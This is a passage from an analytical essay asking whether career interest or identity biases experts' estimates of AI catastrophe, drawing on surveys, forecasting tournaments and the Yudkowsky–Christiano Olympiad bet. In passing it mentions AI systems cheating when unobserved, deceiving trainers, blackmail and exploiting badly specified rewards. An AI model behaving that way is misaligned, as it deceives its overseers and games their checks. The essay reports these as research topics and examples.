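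It is unclear whether such effects should be stronger in a subject as uncertain as AI. Among the experiments Qiao reviews, Mayraz found that stakes shifted beliefs more when people were more uncertain, and Engelmann and colleagues found more wishful thinking when the evidence was more ambiguous. But when Hu and Papadokonstantaki studied people's beliefs about themselves, participants favoured good news most when they knew how accurate it was, and not at all when its accuracy was ambiguous.

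### Thaler's uninformative messages

In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2020) found a way to study motives that people already have. He asked participants factual questions and had them give answers they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low. For each question, they then received a message saying that the truth was higher, or lower, than their answer. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they had to judge which.

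An unbiased person can learn nothing about the source from such a message. Suppose the message is "higher". She thinks there is a 50% chance that the truth is higher, in which case the reliable source would send this message, and a 50% chance that it is lower, in which case the unreliable source would. Both sources are therefore equally likely to send it, whatever she believed at the start. Maria and a properly reasoning Tom would give different answers to the question, but neither should trust "higher" more than "lower".

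People trusted some messages more than others. Thaler found politically motivated reasoning about immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. Because the messages carry no information about their source, the design rules out several errors that don't involve motives, such as giving existing beliefs too much weight or changing one's mind too little.

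Researchers could use this design on AI to test the two charges against each other. They could ask how often a particular model cheated in a published test, get each person's middle estimate, and then send the message. If identity drives both camps, pessimists should trust a "higher" message too much and moderates a "lower" one. If a wish for comfort is the stronger motive, both camps should trust a "lower" message too much.

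The test depends on people giving a true middle estimate. Suppose a pessimist carelessly says 20% when he thinks there is a 60% chance that the true figure is higher. He should then give a 60% chance that the message "higher" came from the reliable source, and he would seem biased when he had only been careless. The experimenter must also know the answer to the question, so nobody can run this test on p(doom) itself.

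### Hiding the results of an AI experiment

Scientists often judge a study after they know its results. Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto (2024) examined whether this allows political preferences to affect the judgment. *Of preferences and priors* reports four studies with 4,010 people, comparing those who rated politically relevant research after seeing its results with those who rated it without seeing them. The second group can't penalize a study for an unwelcome conclusion, so its ratings show how people judge the methods alone. The title of Celniker's earlier dissertation (2022), *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, gives the main finding.

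The same method would suit the dispute over AI. Researchers could describe an alignment experiment in which a team trains a model to behave honestly and then checks whether it cheats when it seems to be unobserved. Moderates and pessimists would rate the methods from 0 to 100. Chance would decide whether each person saw no result, a hopeful one (the model stayed honest) or an alarming one (it cheated). Invented ratings show what a bias on both sides might look like:

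| Result shown | Pessimists' average rating | Moderates' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| Hopeful | 45 | 62 |
| Alarming | 61 | 50 |

Here both camps agree about the methods until they learn the outcome. Pessimists then mark the hopeful version down by 15 points, and moderates mark the alarming one down by 10, although both versions use the same methods.

An honest reader might also mark down the version of an experiment with a very surprising result, since such a result is a reason to suspect a mistake. The researchers should therefore ask people beforehand how likely they think each result is, and choose an experiment for which both camps say about 50%. Surprise then could not explain why either camp marked one version down.

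They would also need to ask what people expect from a *bad* experiment. A pessimist may believe that careless tests tend to miss cheating. Suppose he thinks the experiment is as likely to be flawed as sound, and that a hopeful result has a probability of 0.8 if it is flawed and 0.5 if it is sound. After a hopeful result, the probability that it is flawed should be:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62

He therefore has an honest reason to lower his rating of the methods somewhat, and only a larger drop would suggest bias. As a further check, the researchers could present the same methods and results as a test of a dull piece of software. *Belief in Hydroxychloroquine During the COVID‐19 Pandemic* (2026) describes two experiments that similarly used labels to separate belief in a drug from other differences between believers and non-believers.

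Finding enough people might be the hardest part. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, each of the six groups in the table needs about 63 people, or about 380 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point drop. Showing that one camp is more biased than the other would take far more people, about 500 in each group compared if the camps' biases differ by 5 points. There may not be enough pessimists who can judge an alignment experiment and are willing to take part.

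A clear result would show that knowing the outcome influenced judgements, and in which camp. It would be an average, so it couldn't show that any particular pessimist or moderate was biased. It also wouldn't show how much the bias had changed anyone's weights. In an experiment that Qiao describes, Bolte and Fan (2024) found that people who saw two identical flattering reports about themselves were too ready to treat them as independent evidence. Yet their beliefs about their own test performance showed no significant bias. Similarly, a pessimist could judge a hopeful study unfairly and still give the benign model about the same weight as he would have otherwise.

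The ratings also would not show which weight is right. That depends on how probable the alignment experiment's result would be under the benign model and under the hard one, and people who agree that the experiment's methods are excellent can still disagree about both probabilities.

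## Do people's estimates of AI risk follow their interests?

Experiments on volunteers can show that motives shift judgements, but not that motives have shifted the judgements of people who work on AI. A more direct check is to ask groups with different interests how dangerous they think AI is.

If career interest lowers estimates of AI risk, people who work for AI companies or hold their shares should report less risk than equally informed people who don't. If identity raises estimates, people whose standing depends on AI being dangerous, such as safety researchers and campaigners, should report more risk than equally informed people whose standing doesn't. The comparison has to be between equally informed people because members of either group could have good reasons to disagree with an outsider. An engineer may have used models that nobody outside her company has seen, and a safety researcher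 may have read arguments that the engineer hasn't.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

Few surveys separate these groups. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed about 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About one in ten replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and four of the statements bear most directly on the charges:

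| Statement | Academia | Industry | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

People in industry were a little more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, as you would expect if career interest shaped their views. But they were also less confident about turning AIs off, and they disagreed more strongly than any other group with the idea that safety work is a waste of time. Field's percentages for each career fit 86 answers rather than 111, which would mean 57 academics, 14 people in industry and eight safety researchers. With groups this small, the gap of 0.30 between industry and academia on whether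 the risks are overstated has a standard error of roughly 0.36, so it could easily be chance.

Safety researchers in the survey gave much higher estimates of AI risk than everyone else. This fits the charge that identity raises estimates, though most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and that fellowship also funded the survey.

Field found that answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off, and that the risks are overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. These clusters resemble the benign and hard models, although agreeing with a statement differs from assigning a weight to a model.

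Those who held the tool view also knew less about AI safety. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different aims would all pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on.

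Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, there is less scepticism for career interest to explain. But scepticism may instead cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to learn the vocabulary. The link is also weak in places. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with calling the risks overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in those answers.

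The survey included a small test of whether information changes minds. Field randomly gave each participant one of four readings: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions barely changed, and no reading had a clearly different effect from the others. But a short excerpt conveys much less than knowledge of a subject, so this isn't strong evidence against the idea that ignorance affects people's opinions.

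AI researchers often suspect the other side of ignorance. In 2023, AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, asked several hundred of them to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

### What the large surveys can and can't separate

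That survey covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Their median estimate for extremely bad outcomes in general was 5%, and it varied little with seniority. This is mild evidence against the charge that career interest shapes the estimates, because senior researchers have invested more of their lives in AI, although junior ones have more future salary to lose.

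AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results. AI Impacts received replies from 2,052 of 19,874 addresses and kept 1,580 people in the analysis. On the most general wording of the question, the median estimate had risen from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 26% of respondents put the risk at 25% or more.

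These headline figures pool company and university researchers, so they can't show whether the two groups differ. The team that ran the survey also thinks it probably includes too few people from the companies building the most advanced systems. AI Impacts took researchers' addresses from conferences where these companies now publish less. The survey is therefore most likely to miss the employees with the most valuable shares.

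Even a perfect split between industry and academia would leave most of the disagreement unexplained. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the middle 90% of researchers ranged from 0% to 70%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Suppose half of them worked in industry and gave estimates 5 points lower on average. The difference between the two groups would account for only about 1% of the total variation:

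2.5² / 23² ≈ 0.012

A survey would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap. A founder's stake is much larger than an ordinary salary and might have a larger effect, but there are few founders to survey.

A gap of a few points could also come from differences in the questions asked. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave extinction or a similar loss of power at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio mentions, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. We would therefore learn little about whether people's interests affect their estimates by comparing employees who answered one question with academics who answered another.

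### Warnings from inside the companies

Many people with a stake in AI companies have spoken publicly about the danger, although the simplest version of the career charge implies that they would keep quiet. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

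The statement doesn't give a probability, so a signatory could think the risk is 2% or 60%. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of the whole frontier. They don't ask any company to slow down alone, and controlling the pace for everyone would hurt each company less than stopping while its rivals carried on. The signatures are good evidence that a stake doesn't prevent people from acknowledging danger, but their estimates might still be higher without one.

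Palisade Research, a nonprofit, collected estimates of AI risk in filmed interviews. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade had released 12 of its 22 interviews and acknowledged that its interviewees were unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams were overrepresented.

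Safety staff at AI companies are a difficult case for both charges because their interests conflict. Their shares give them a reason to think the company should carry on, while their role gives them a reason to think the danger is real. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Believing that the danger is serious but that his work reduces it would suit both interests, though the belief may also be true.

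### Did forecasters with less at stake give lower estimates?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated various threats to humanity. Grace and colleagues give the median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
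| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The groups' estimates rank roughly as the charge of identity predicts. People who study existential risk for a living gave the highest figure, over 12 times the superforecasters'. But there were only 15 of them, and their interval overlaps heavily with the AI experts'. Experts on nuclear and biological weapons don't owe their standing to AI, yet their median was about five times the superforecasters'. Perhaps people come to expect disasters after years of studying them, or those who already expect disasters choose to study them.

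Superforecasters have interests too. Their reputation depends on making sober forecasts, and those who pride themselves on not getting carried away may find a dramatic conclusion embarrassing. How much their good track records should count is a separate matter, since those records cover questions that resolved within a few years. Their estimates are also now mainly of historical interest, because the tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT.

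The institute followed it with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. At the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) note in *Why They Disagree* that months of structured interaction produced little convergence.

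If the groups disagreed only because each was unaware of the other's arguments, this much discussion should have narrowed the gap. The remaining gap is a problem for explanations based on ignorance, such as Field's, at least among people as well informed as these. It doesn't show what motivates either group, since both pride and honest differences in starting assumptions would persist through a long argument.

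The institute now runs a continuing panel of AI experts and superforecasters and compares their answers with the public's. According to a Bloomberg article published in Greek by Insider.gr, the institute asked in late spring 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg's own view was that AI probably won't kill us all, but that the odds are worryingly high. The panel's question covers many disasters that humanity would survive, so a higher figure than in 2022 wouldn't by itself show that anyone had become more pessimistic.

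The average expert on the panel predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. This is a forecast of other people's opinions, so an expert who thinks her colleagues are biased could give a figure far from her own probability of rapid progress. The institute reworded this result after a reader criticised it, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, its launch announcement.

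Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Those executives have an obvious interest in promising investors rapid progress, though they have also seen more of what is coming. It is less clear how this interest affects their p(doom), because talk of danger can also serve as marketing.

Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with far less disagreement than among the researchers. The models have no careers to protect, but they can't serve as disinterested judges. Their answers probably repeat what people have written, including the published surveys, and the companies that train the models influence those answers.

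### Where the arguments diverge

Koçak and her colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement in what people say, in work first released in 2025 and revised in September 2026. They used several language models to break down Lex Fridman podcast interviews from 2018 to March 2026 into conclusions and the premises behind them. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They then paired optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met, and identified the premises that contradicted each other.

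A disagreement counted as a root if settling the others wouldn't make it disappear. The kinds of premise behind these root disagreements differed from the kinds people used most:

| Kind of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

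Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but their predictions differ. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks good AIs could contain the damage from bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks AI systems will keep modifying themselves and that there will be no second chance after a failure.

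Koçak and colleagues study stated reasons and make no claim about why people give them. An employee who worries about her shares won't cite those shares as a reason. She is more likely to find LeCun's forecast of gradual progress convincing, and a pessimist attached to his cause is more likely to find Yampolskiy's convincing. Forecasts and causal claims are the easiest premises to distort, because nobody can check them yet. So their result is equally consistent with motivated reasoning on both sides and with honest disagreement.

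Someone who says that LeCun's employer influenced him could try to show that it influenced his view of how gradually AI will improve. That is easier to investigate than an influence on his attitude to AI in general.

The podcast is also a filtered source, because its host chooses the guests and people with strong opinions probably make better guests. The pessimists' arguments contained slightly more premises on average than the optimists' (5.85 against 5.47), but this may only mean that the pessimists felt a greater need to explain themselves.

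### Who joins, who stays and who bothers to argue

Selection can produce every group difference described so far. Imagine 1,000 graduates, half of whom put the risk at 40% and half at 5%. Among the worried half, 100 go into AI safety and 25 take jobs building AI. Among the unworried half, 10 go into safety and 100 build AI. The average estimates in the two professions are then:

Safety: (100 × 40% + 10 × 5%) / 110 ≈ 37%

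Building AI: (25 × 40% + 100 × 5%) / 125 = 12%

A survey would show a gap of 25 points, although nobody's job had changed their mind. If 20 of the 25 worried builders then resigned in protest, the average among those who remained would fall to about 7%, again without anyone changing their mind. An outsider might conclude that working there had made people complacent.

Survey results also depend on who chooses to take part. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered a version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had probably come because the subject already worried them, though the question's wording and date also differed. Selection can also skew results the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario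 Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential, though these researchers may expect AI to be powerful without expecting it to be safe.

A similar process affects the quality of the arguments on each side. People who become convinced that AI will probably kill everyone have a strong reason to spend years writing about it, answering objections and raising money to persuade others, while people who find the same argument weak usually go back to their own work. Suppose 100 people find the argument convincing and 900 don't, and that 20% of the first group but only 1% of the second write a careful essay. A newcomer will find 20 careful essays for the argument and nine against it, even though nine times as many people find it unconvincing as convincing.

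The sceptics who do write often have another motive, such as anger at the people involved or enjoyment of mocking them. Even if they are right, their criticism will tend to be ruder and less thorough than the case it attacks. A newcomer comparing the two literatures could easily mistake this difference for evidence that the hard model is true. The difference isn't evidence that the model is false either, because people who correctly see a danger also work harder than people who doubt it.

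If governments restrict AI, companies will have more reason to pay for well-argued scepticism about AI risk, as fossil-fuel companies paid for doubts about climate change. Readers would then have better criticism, but also more reason to ask who paid for it.

### What medicine learned from industry funding

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because drug companies pay for many trials of their own products. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined studies that compared industry-funded research on drugs and devices with other research. Industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. The usual checks for weak methods didn't explain the difference.

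Other research shows how some of the difference arises. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared published antidepressant trials with the records that companies had filed with the US drug regulator. Of the 38 trials the regulator considered positive, 37 appeared in journals. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. As a result, nearly every trial in the journals seemed to have succeeded.

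The dispute over AI lacks several things that made these comparisons possible. Independent researchers can test a manufacturer's drug themselves, but there is no independent measurement of p(doom). The regulator had a list of trials to compare with those published in journals, but nobody keeps a list of the estimates that people considered and dropped. It is also harder to tell who is independent, because academics may hope for a job at an AI company or receive money from one, and many safety researchers depend on donors who fear AI.

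Selection also complicates the medical evidence, because a company may prefer to fund trials of products it already expects to work. Researchers can partly deal with this by comparing trials of the same drug. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to compare a company's safety tests with outsiders' tests of the same model. If companies consistently reported fewer dangerous behaviours than outsiders did, that would be good evidence that their interests affected the tests or the reporting. It would be much weaker evidence that those interests had affected any employee's estimate of extinction risk.

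### Asking the same people before and after

The most useful study would ask the same people for their estimates before and after they join or leave an AI company. Public statements by people who have resigned can't replace it. For example, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June 2026 and later said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Because he said this after leaving, it can't show whether working there had lowered his own estimate.

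The study would also need a comparison group, because news about AI changes everyone's estimates. People who received an offer from an AI company but stayed at a university would be a good choice. Invented results might look like this:

| | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined an AI company | 20% | 15% | −5 points |
| Had an offer but stayed at a university | 20% | 23% | +3 points |

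If alarming news raised the second group's average by 3 points, it would probably have raised the first group's by about as much. The estimated effect of joining is therefore −5 − 3 = −8 points. Little pointed out that we can't tell from a single estimate whether it reflects a bias or an unusual starting assumption. The study avoids much of this problem by measuring changes.

New employees learn things that outsiders don't know, so an 8-point fall in their estimates could still be honest. Tracking the estimates of people who leave would help separate the explanations. A former employee keeps most of what she learned but loses her salary and, in time, her daily contact with colleagues. Her estimate should stay low if knowledge lowered it, but drift back up if pay or the company's culture did, though more slowly if she still holds shares.

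Many people leave their jobs because they have become more worried about AI, which would make leaving appear to raise their estimates of the risk. Researchers should therefore collect estimates every few months, starting long before anyone decides to resign, and pay special attention to people who leave for unrelated reasons, such as redundancy or a partner's move. The answers would have to be confidential, especially if Coxon is right that senior staff express more fear in private than in the press. And since Falk and Zimmermann found that writing down an estimate makes people reluctant to change it, researchers should ask some participants for their first estimate only after they change jobs, to check whether asking the others earlier affected their later answers.

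Such a study would need only about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, if the changes in individual estimates had a standard deviation of 15 points. AI Impacts already writes to thousands of researchers in each survey round, and some of them presumably change employers between rounds.

The charge against pessimists needs the same test. Researchers could follow people who join safety organisations, and might even be able to randomise who joins. A safety fellowship with 40 places and 80 equally good finalists could choose its fellows by lottery, then ask all 80 finalists for their risk estimates every year. If a gap opened between the two groups, prior worry couldn't explain it. The researchers would still have to find out how much of the gap came from what the fellows had learned and how much from their new friends and careers.

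## Can forecasts, bets and changes of mind show who is resisting the evidence?

Tracking people from job to job would take years, but people who forecast in public have already left a record. Bouchard, for example, complained that Yudkowsky's core views hadn't changed despite the success of modern AI. This complaint assumes that an honest forecaster would have changed their views by now, so it needs a standard for how much a forecast should change.

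### How much should a forecast move?

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021) offer a standard for judging changes of mind that doesn't require knowing the evidence. They argue that someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting more certain.

They measure the uncertainty in a probability p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. For a single change from p to q, a little algebra gives:

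movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − q)

An unbiased forecaster can't expect her probability to rise or fall, because if she expected it to be higher tomorrow she should raise it today. The average value of q is therefore p, and the right-hand side averages zero, so her expected movement equals her expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty is left once everyone knows the answer, so her expected movement over the whole period is p(1 − p), where p is her starting probability.

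Suppose a moderate's p(doom) rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and falls back to 0.50 twice during a year of headlines. Her movement is 4 × 0.2² = 0.16, but her uncertainty is 0.25 at both the start and the end, which looks like overreaction.

But one series of forecasts proves little. Suppose she received four reports, each with a 70% chance of pointing the right way. The first would move a perfect reasoner from 50% to either 70% or 30%. The second has a 42% chance of contradicting the first, which would return her to 50%. The probability of two such round trips is 0.42², or about 18%. Augenblick and Rabin prove that someone who starts at 50% can be called biased at the usual 5% level if her total movement on one question exceeds about 2.07, and they suspect the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Even reaching 1.31 would take more than 30 swings of 20 points.

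Someone who changes his forecast too little is even harder to catch. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. Each quiet day raises his chances very slightly, so an honest forecaster can go from 50% to 100% in many tiny steps, and his movement, the sum of the squared changes, will be almost zero. So no single series of forecasts can show that someone moved too little. A pessimist whose p(doom) stays at 0.95 has zero movement and zero fall in uncertainty, so he passes the test every year until the question resolves. If he is right about doom, nobody will be left to apply the test. If AI turns out to be safe, he drops from 0.95 to 0, and his movement is about 0.90, against a fall in uncertainty of about 0.05.

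The test has two other gaps. A single change from exactly 50% always passes, however unjustified, because 2p − 1 is then zero. Someone who ignores a whole source of information also passes, because she behaves like a person who never received it. A pessimist who refuses to read any company's safety tests could therefore have a perfect score. Augenblick and Rabin note that a version that checks for drift towards a chosen point would probably detect motivated beliefs better, but its user must know that point beforehand.

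The test becomes useful with enough forecasts. Their rule of thumb is to collect at least 3 units of movement. A question that starts at 50% is expected to produce 0.25 of a unit, so 12 resolved questions would be enough. A question that starts at 95% is expected to produce less than 0.05, so a forecaster would need 64. Nobody can collect 64 resolved questions about extinction, but people could collect that many smaller questions about AI.

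Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and people who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others. Their usual fault was therefore changing their minds too much, whereas moderates and pessimists accuse each other of stubbornness. Failing the test also wouldn't reveal a motive. Too much movement can come from overreacting to news, and too little from confirmation bias or underreacting, and any of these can happen without the person wanting a particular answer.

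### Does either side make predictions that could fail?

Barnett and colleagues, whose essay compared the case for doom to theology, say that Yudkowsky and Soares explain everything without predicting anything. They say the pair did not foresee language models or how easily companies would get such capable AI to behave in a friendly way, and later argued that their theory had been compatible with both all along. Barnett and his colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a hostile superintelligence, but they want a theory that also predicts something about the weaker systems that come first.

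Yudkowsky and Soares discount the friendliness of chatbots because companies trained them until they acted friendly, so a chatbot would act that way whatever its underlying goals were. Barnett and his colleagues answer that one could say the same of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office, since he might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison is not quite fair, because we trust the co-worker partly on the basis that very few people poison their co-workers, and nobody has comparable experience with the goals of advanced AI.

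A pessimist can reasonably treat bad behaviour as stronger evidence than good behaviour. Suppose an AI system has a 95% chance of behaving well throughout a test if the benign model of AI is right and a 90% chance if the hard model is right. Good behaviour then favours the benign model by a factor of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Bad behaviour has a 5% chance under the benign model and a 10% chance under the hard one, so it favours the hard model by a factor of 2. Someone who sees only the pessimist's reactions may think he is ignoring good news and exaggerating bad news, but he has made no error unless he gives good behaviour no weight at all.

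The commenter who replied that some failures may appear only in far more capable systems gave deception as an example. A person can already think up ways for an AI to deceive its trainers, the commenter said, even if no current AI could. The commenter also complained that when researchers do produce dangerous behaviour, critics call the experiment a toy or say the researchers induced the result.

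The pessimists' first argument is sound, but if today's systems are too weak to test the hard model, they are also too weak to support it. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of blackmail and cheating by these systems as what their theory predicts. They can consistently do so only if they accept that an absence of such cases would have counted against the theory.

A correct prediction also gives no reason to favour the person who made it over rivals who would have predicted the same thing. Bouchard pointed out that engineers had seen AI systems exploit badly chosen rewards before MIRI existed. In a bicycle simulation from 1998, researchers rewarded an AI for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. A pessimist who predicted that future systems would also exploit their rewards was right, but a moderate who knew about the bicycle simulation could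 have predicted it too.

Moderates should also have to say what would lower the weight they give the benign model. The essay by Barnett and his colleagues suggests two answers. They argue that developers made models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 more controllable by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them, and that AI will pass through a long stage in which it can resist control only sometimes. They also think the most plausible future risks have direct precedents in current systems. Someone who holds these views should give the benign model less weight if several generations of AI in a row become harder to control despite the fixes, or if a serious failure appears and nobody had seen a milder form of it before. A moderate who treats every failure that testers catch as proof that testing works, and every clean test as proof that AI is safe, has made her own theory unfalsifiable.

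### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, chose an event on which their forecasts disagreed, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Gifted school pupils attempt six very hard problems at the Olympiad, and about 8% of them win gold.

Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), after an exchange in November 2021. The bet was on whether an AI would earn gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within its time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. They bet credibility rather than money. If an AI won gold, the result would favor Yudkowsky by a factor of 2, because he had given it twice the probability.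 If none did, it would favor Christiano by a factor of 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which met the silver-medal standard. DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard a year later, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. IT-Online reports that DeepMind's system solved five of the six problems perfectly and that Olympiad coordinators certified its score of 35 points. OpenAI claimed the same score for an experimental model, in an announcement that the blogger Simon Willison reproduced.

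It was unclear whether the AI had to exist before the 2025 contest or only by the end of that year. Christiano admitted on a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that the two of them had said both at different times. The market resolved to yes, and a commenter on the original post says that Christiano confirmed it.

Yudkowsky won, but his forecast was only 16%, so he hadn't expected to. One reader had said 30%, and another thought that most people working in deep learning would have gone above 16%. Christiano originally suggested that an observer who had trusted the two men equally could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. He soon moved this suggestion to a footnote, because neither man had thought very carefully about the question. Another commenter had proposed an update of about 5% instead.

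The better part of the post is Christiano's list of how he would change his mind. If an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff" (a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities) from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would raise them somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. He thought the result would mainly test his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that he would learn little from it about deep facts about intelligence.

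Both of Christiano's updates concern how fast AI advances. The weights depend on how difficult AI is to align, and a maths medal is only indirect evidence about that. For instance, a hard (sudden) takeoff would leave less time to find and fix problems. Suppose someone gives the benign model a weight of 0.6 if takeoff is gradual and 0.4 if it is hard. When her probability of a hard takeoff rises from 0.3 to 0.5, her overall weight on the benign model falls from 0.54 to 0.50. With the usual illustrative probabilities of catastrophe (0.05 under the benign model and 0.95 under the other), this large change of mind about speed raises her p(doom) by less than four percentage points, from about 0.46 to 0.50.

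Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for a better bet, on a claim that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could make an extremely surprising prediction. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve before "the end of days". Yudkowsky did name some events he thought more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. That is also a disagreement about how AI will advance.

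Betting on catastrophe is awkward because a pessimist who wins can't collect. A reader of Barnett's essay discussed a way round this with Vasco Grilo, who thinks extinction this century very unlikely. Grilo would hand over $1,000 immediately and get back $2,000, adjusted for the growth of global stocks, at the end of 2034. The reader would come out ahead on average if the money had more than a 50% chance of being useless by then. But the reader expected money to lose its value if AI produced "infinite abundance" as well as if it killed everyone, so the bet would again mostly measure beliefs about how fast AI will advance. Grilo also guessed there was a 25% chance of not being repaid for ordinary reasons, and the terms of the bet would have to allow for that.

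### Old forecasts and expert forecasts

Yudkowsky has a longer forecasting record. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argues that people should be wary of relying too much on Yudkowsky's estimates, because his record is at best fairly mixed and he tends to state dramatic views with too much confidence. Garfinkel's examples include Yudkowsky's predictions that nanotechnology would soon cause extinction and that his own team could build human-level AI before 2010.

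Neither of these forecasts was about how hard AI is to align. The second overestimated the speed of progress, whereas the 16% in the Olympiad forecast turned out to be too low. The nanotechnology forecast is more relevant to the charge that he has a taste for drama, since he wrongly predicted the end of the world, but it is only one forecast and concerns a different technology.

Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky treated early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive when they still had crucial gaps. If so, Yudkowsky once gave the hard model more weight than his reasons supported. But no event has settled how much weight those arguments deserved, so Garfinkel's criticism is a judgement that can't be scored like a forecast.

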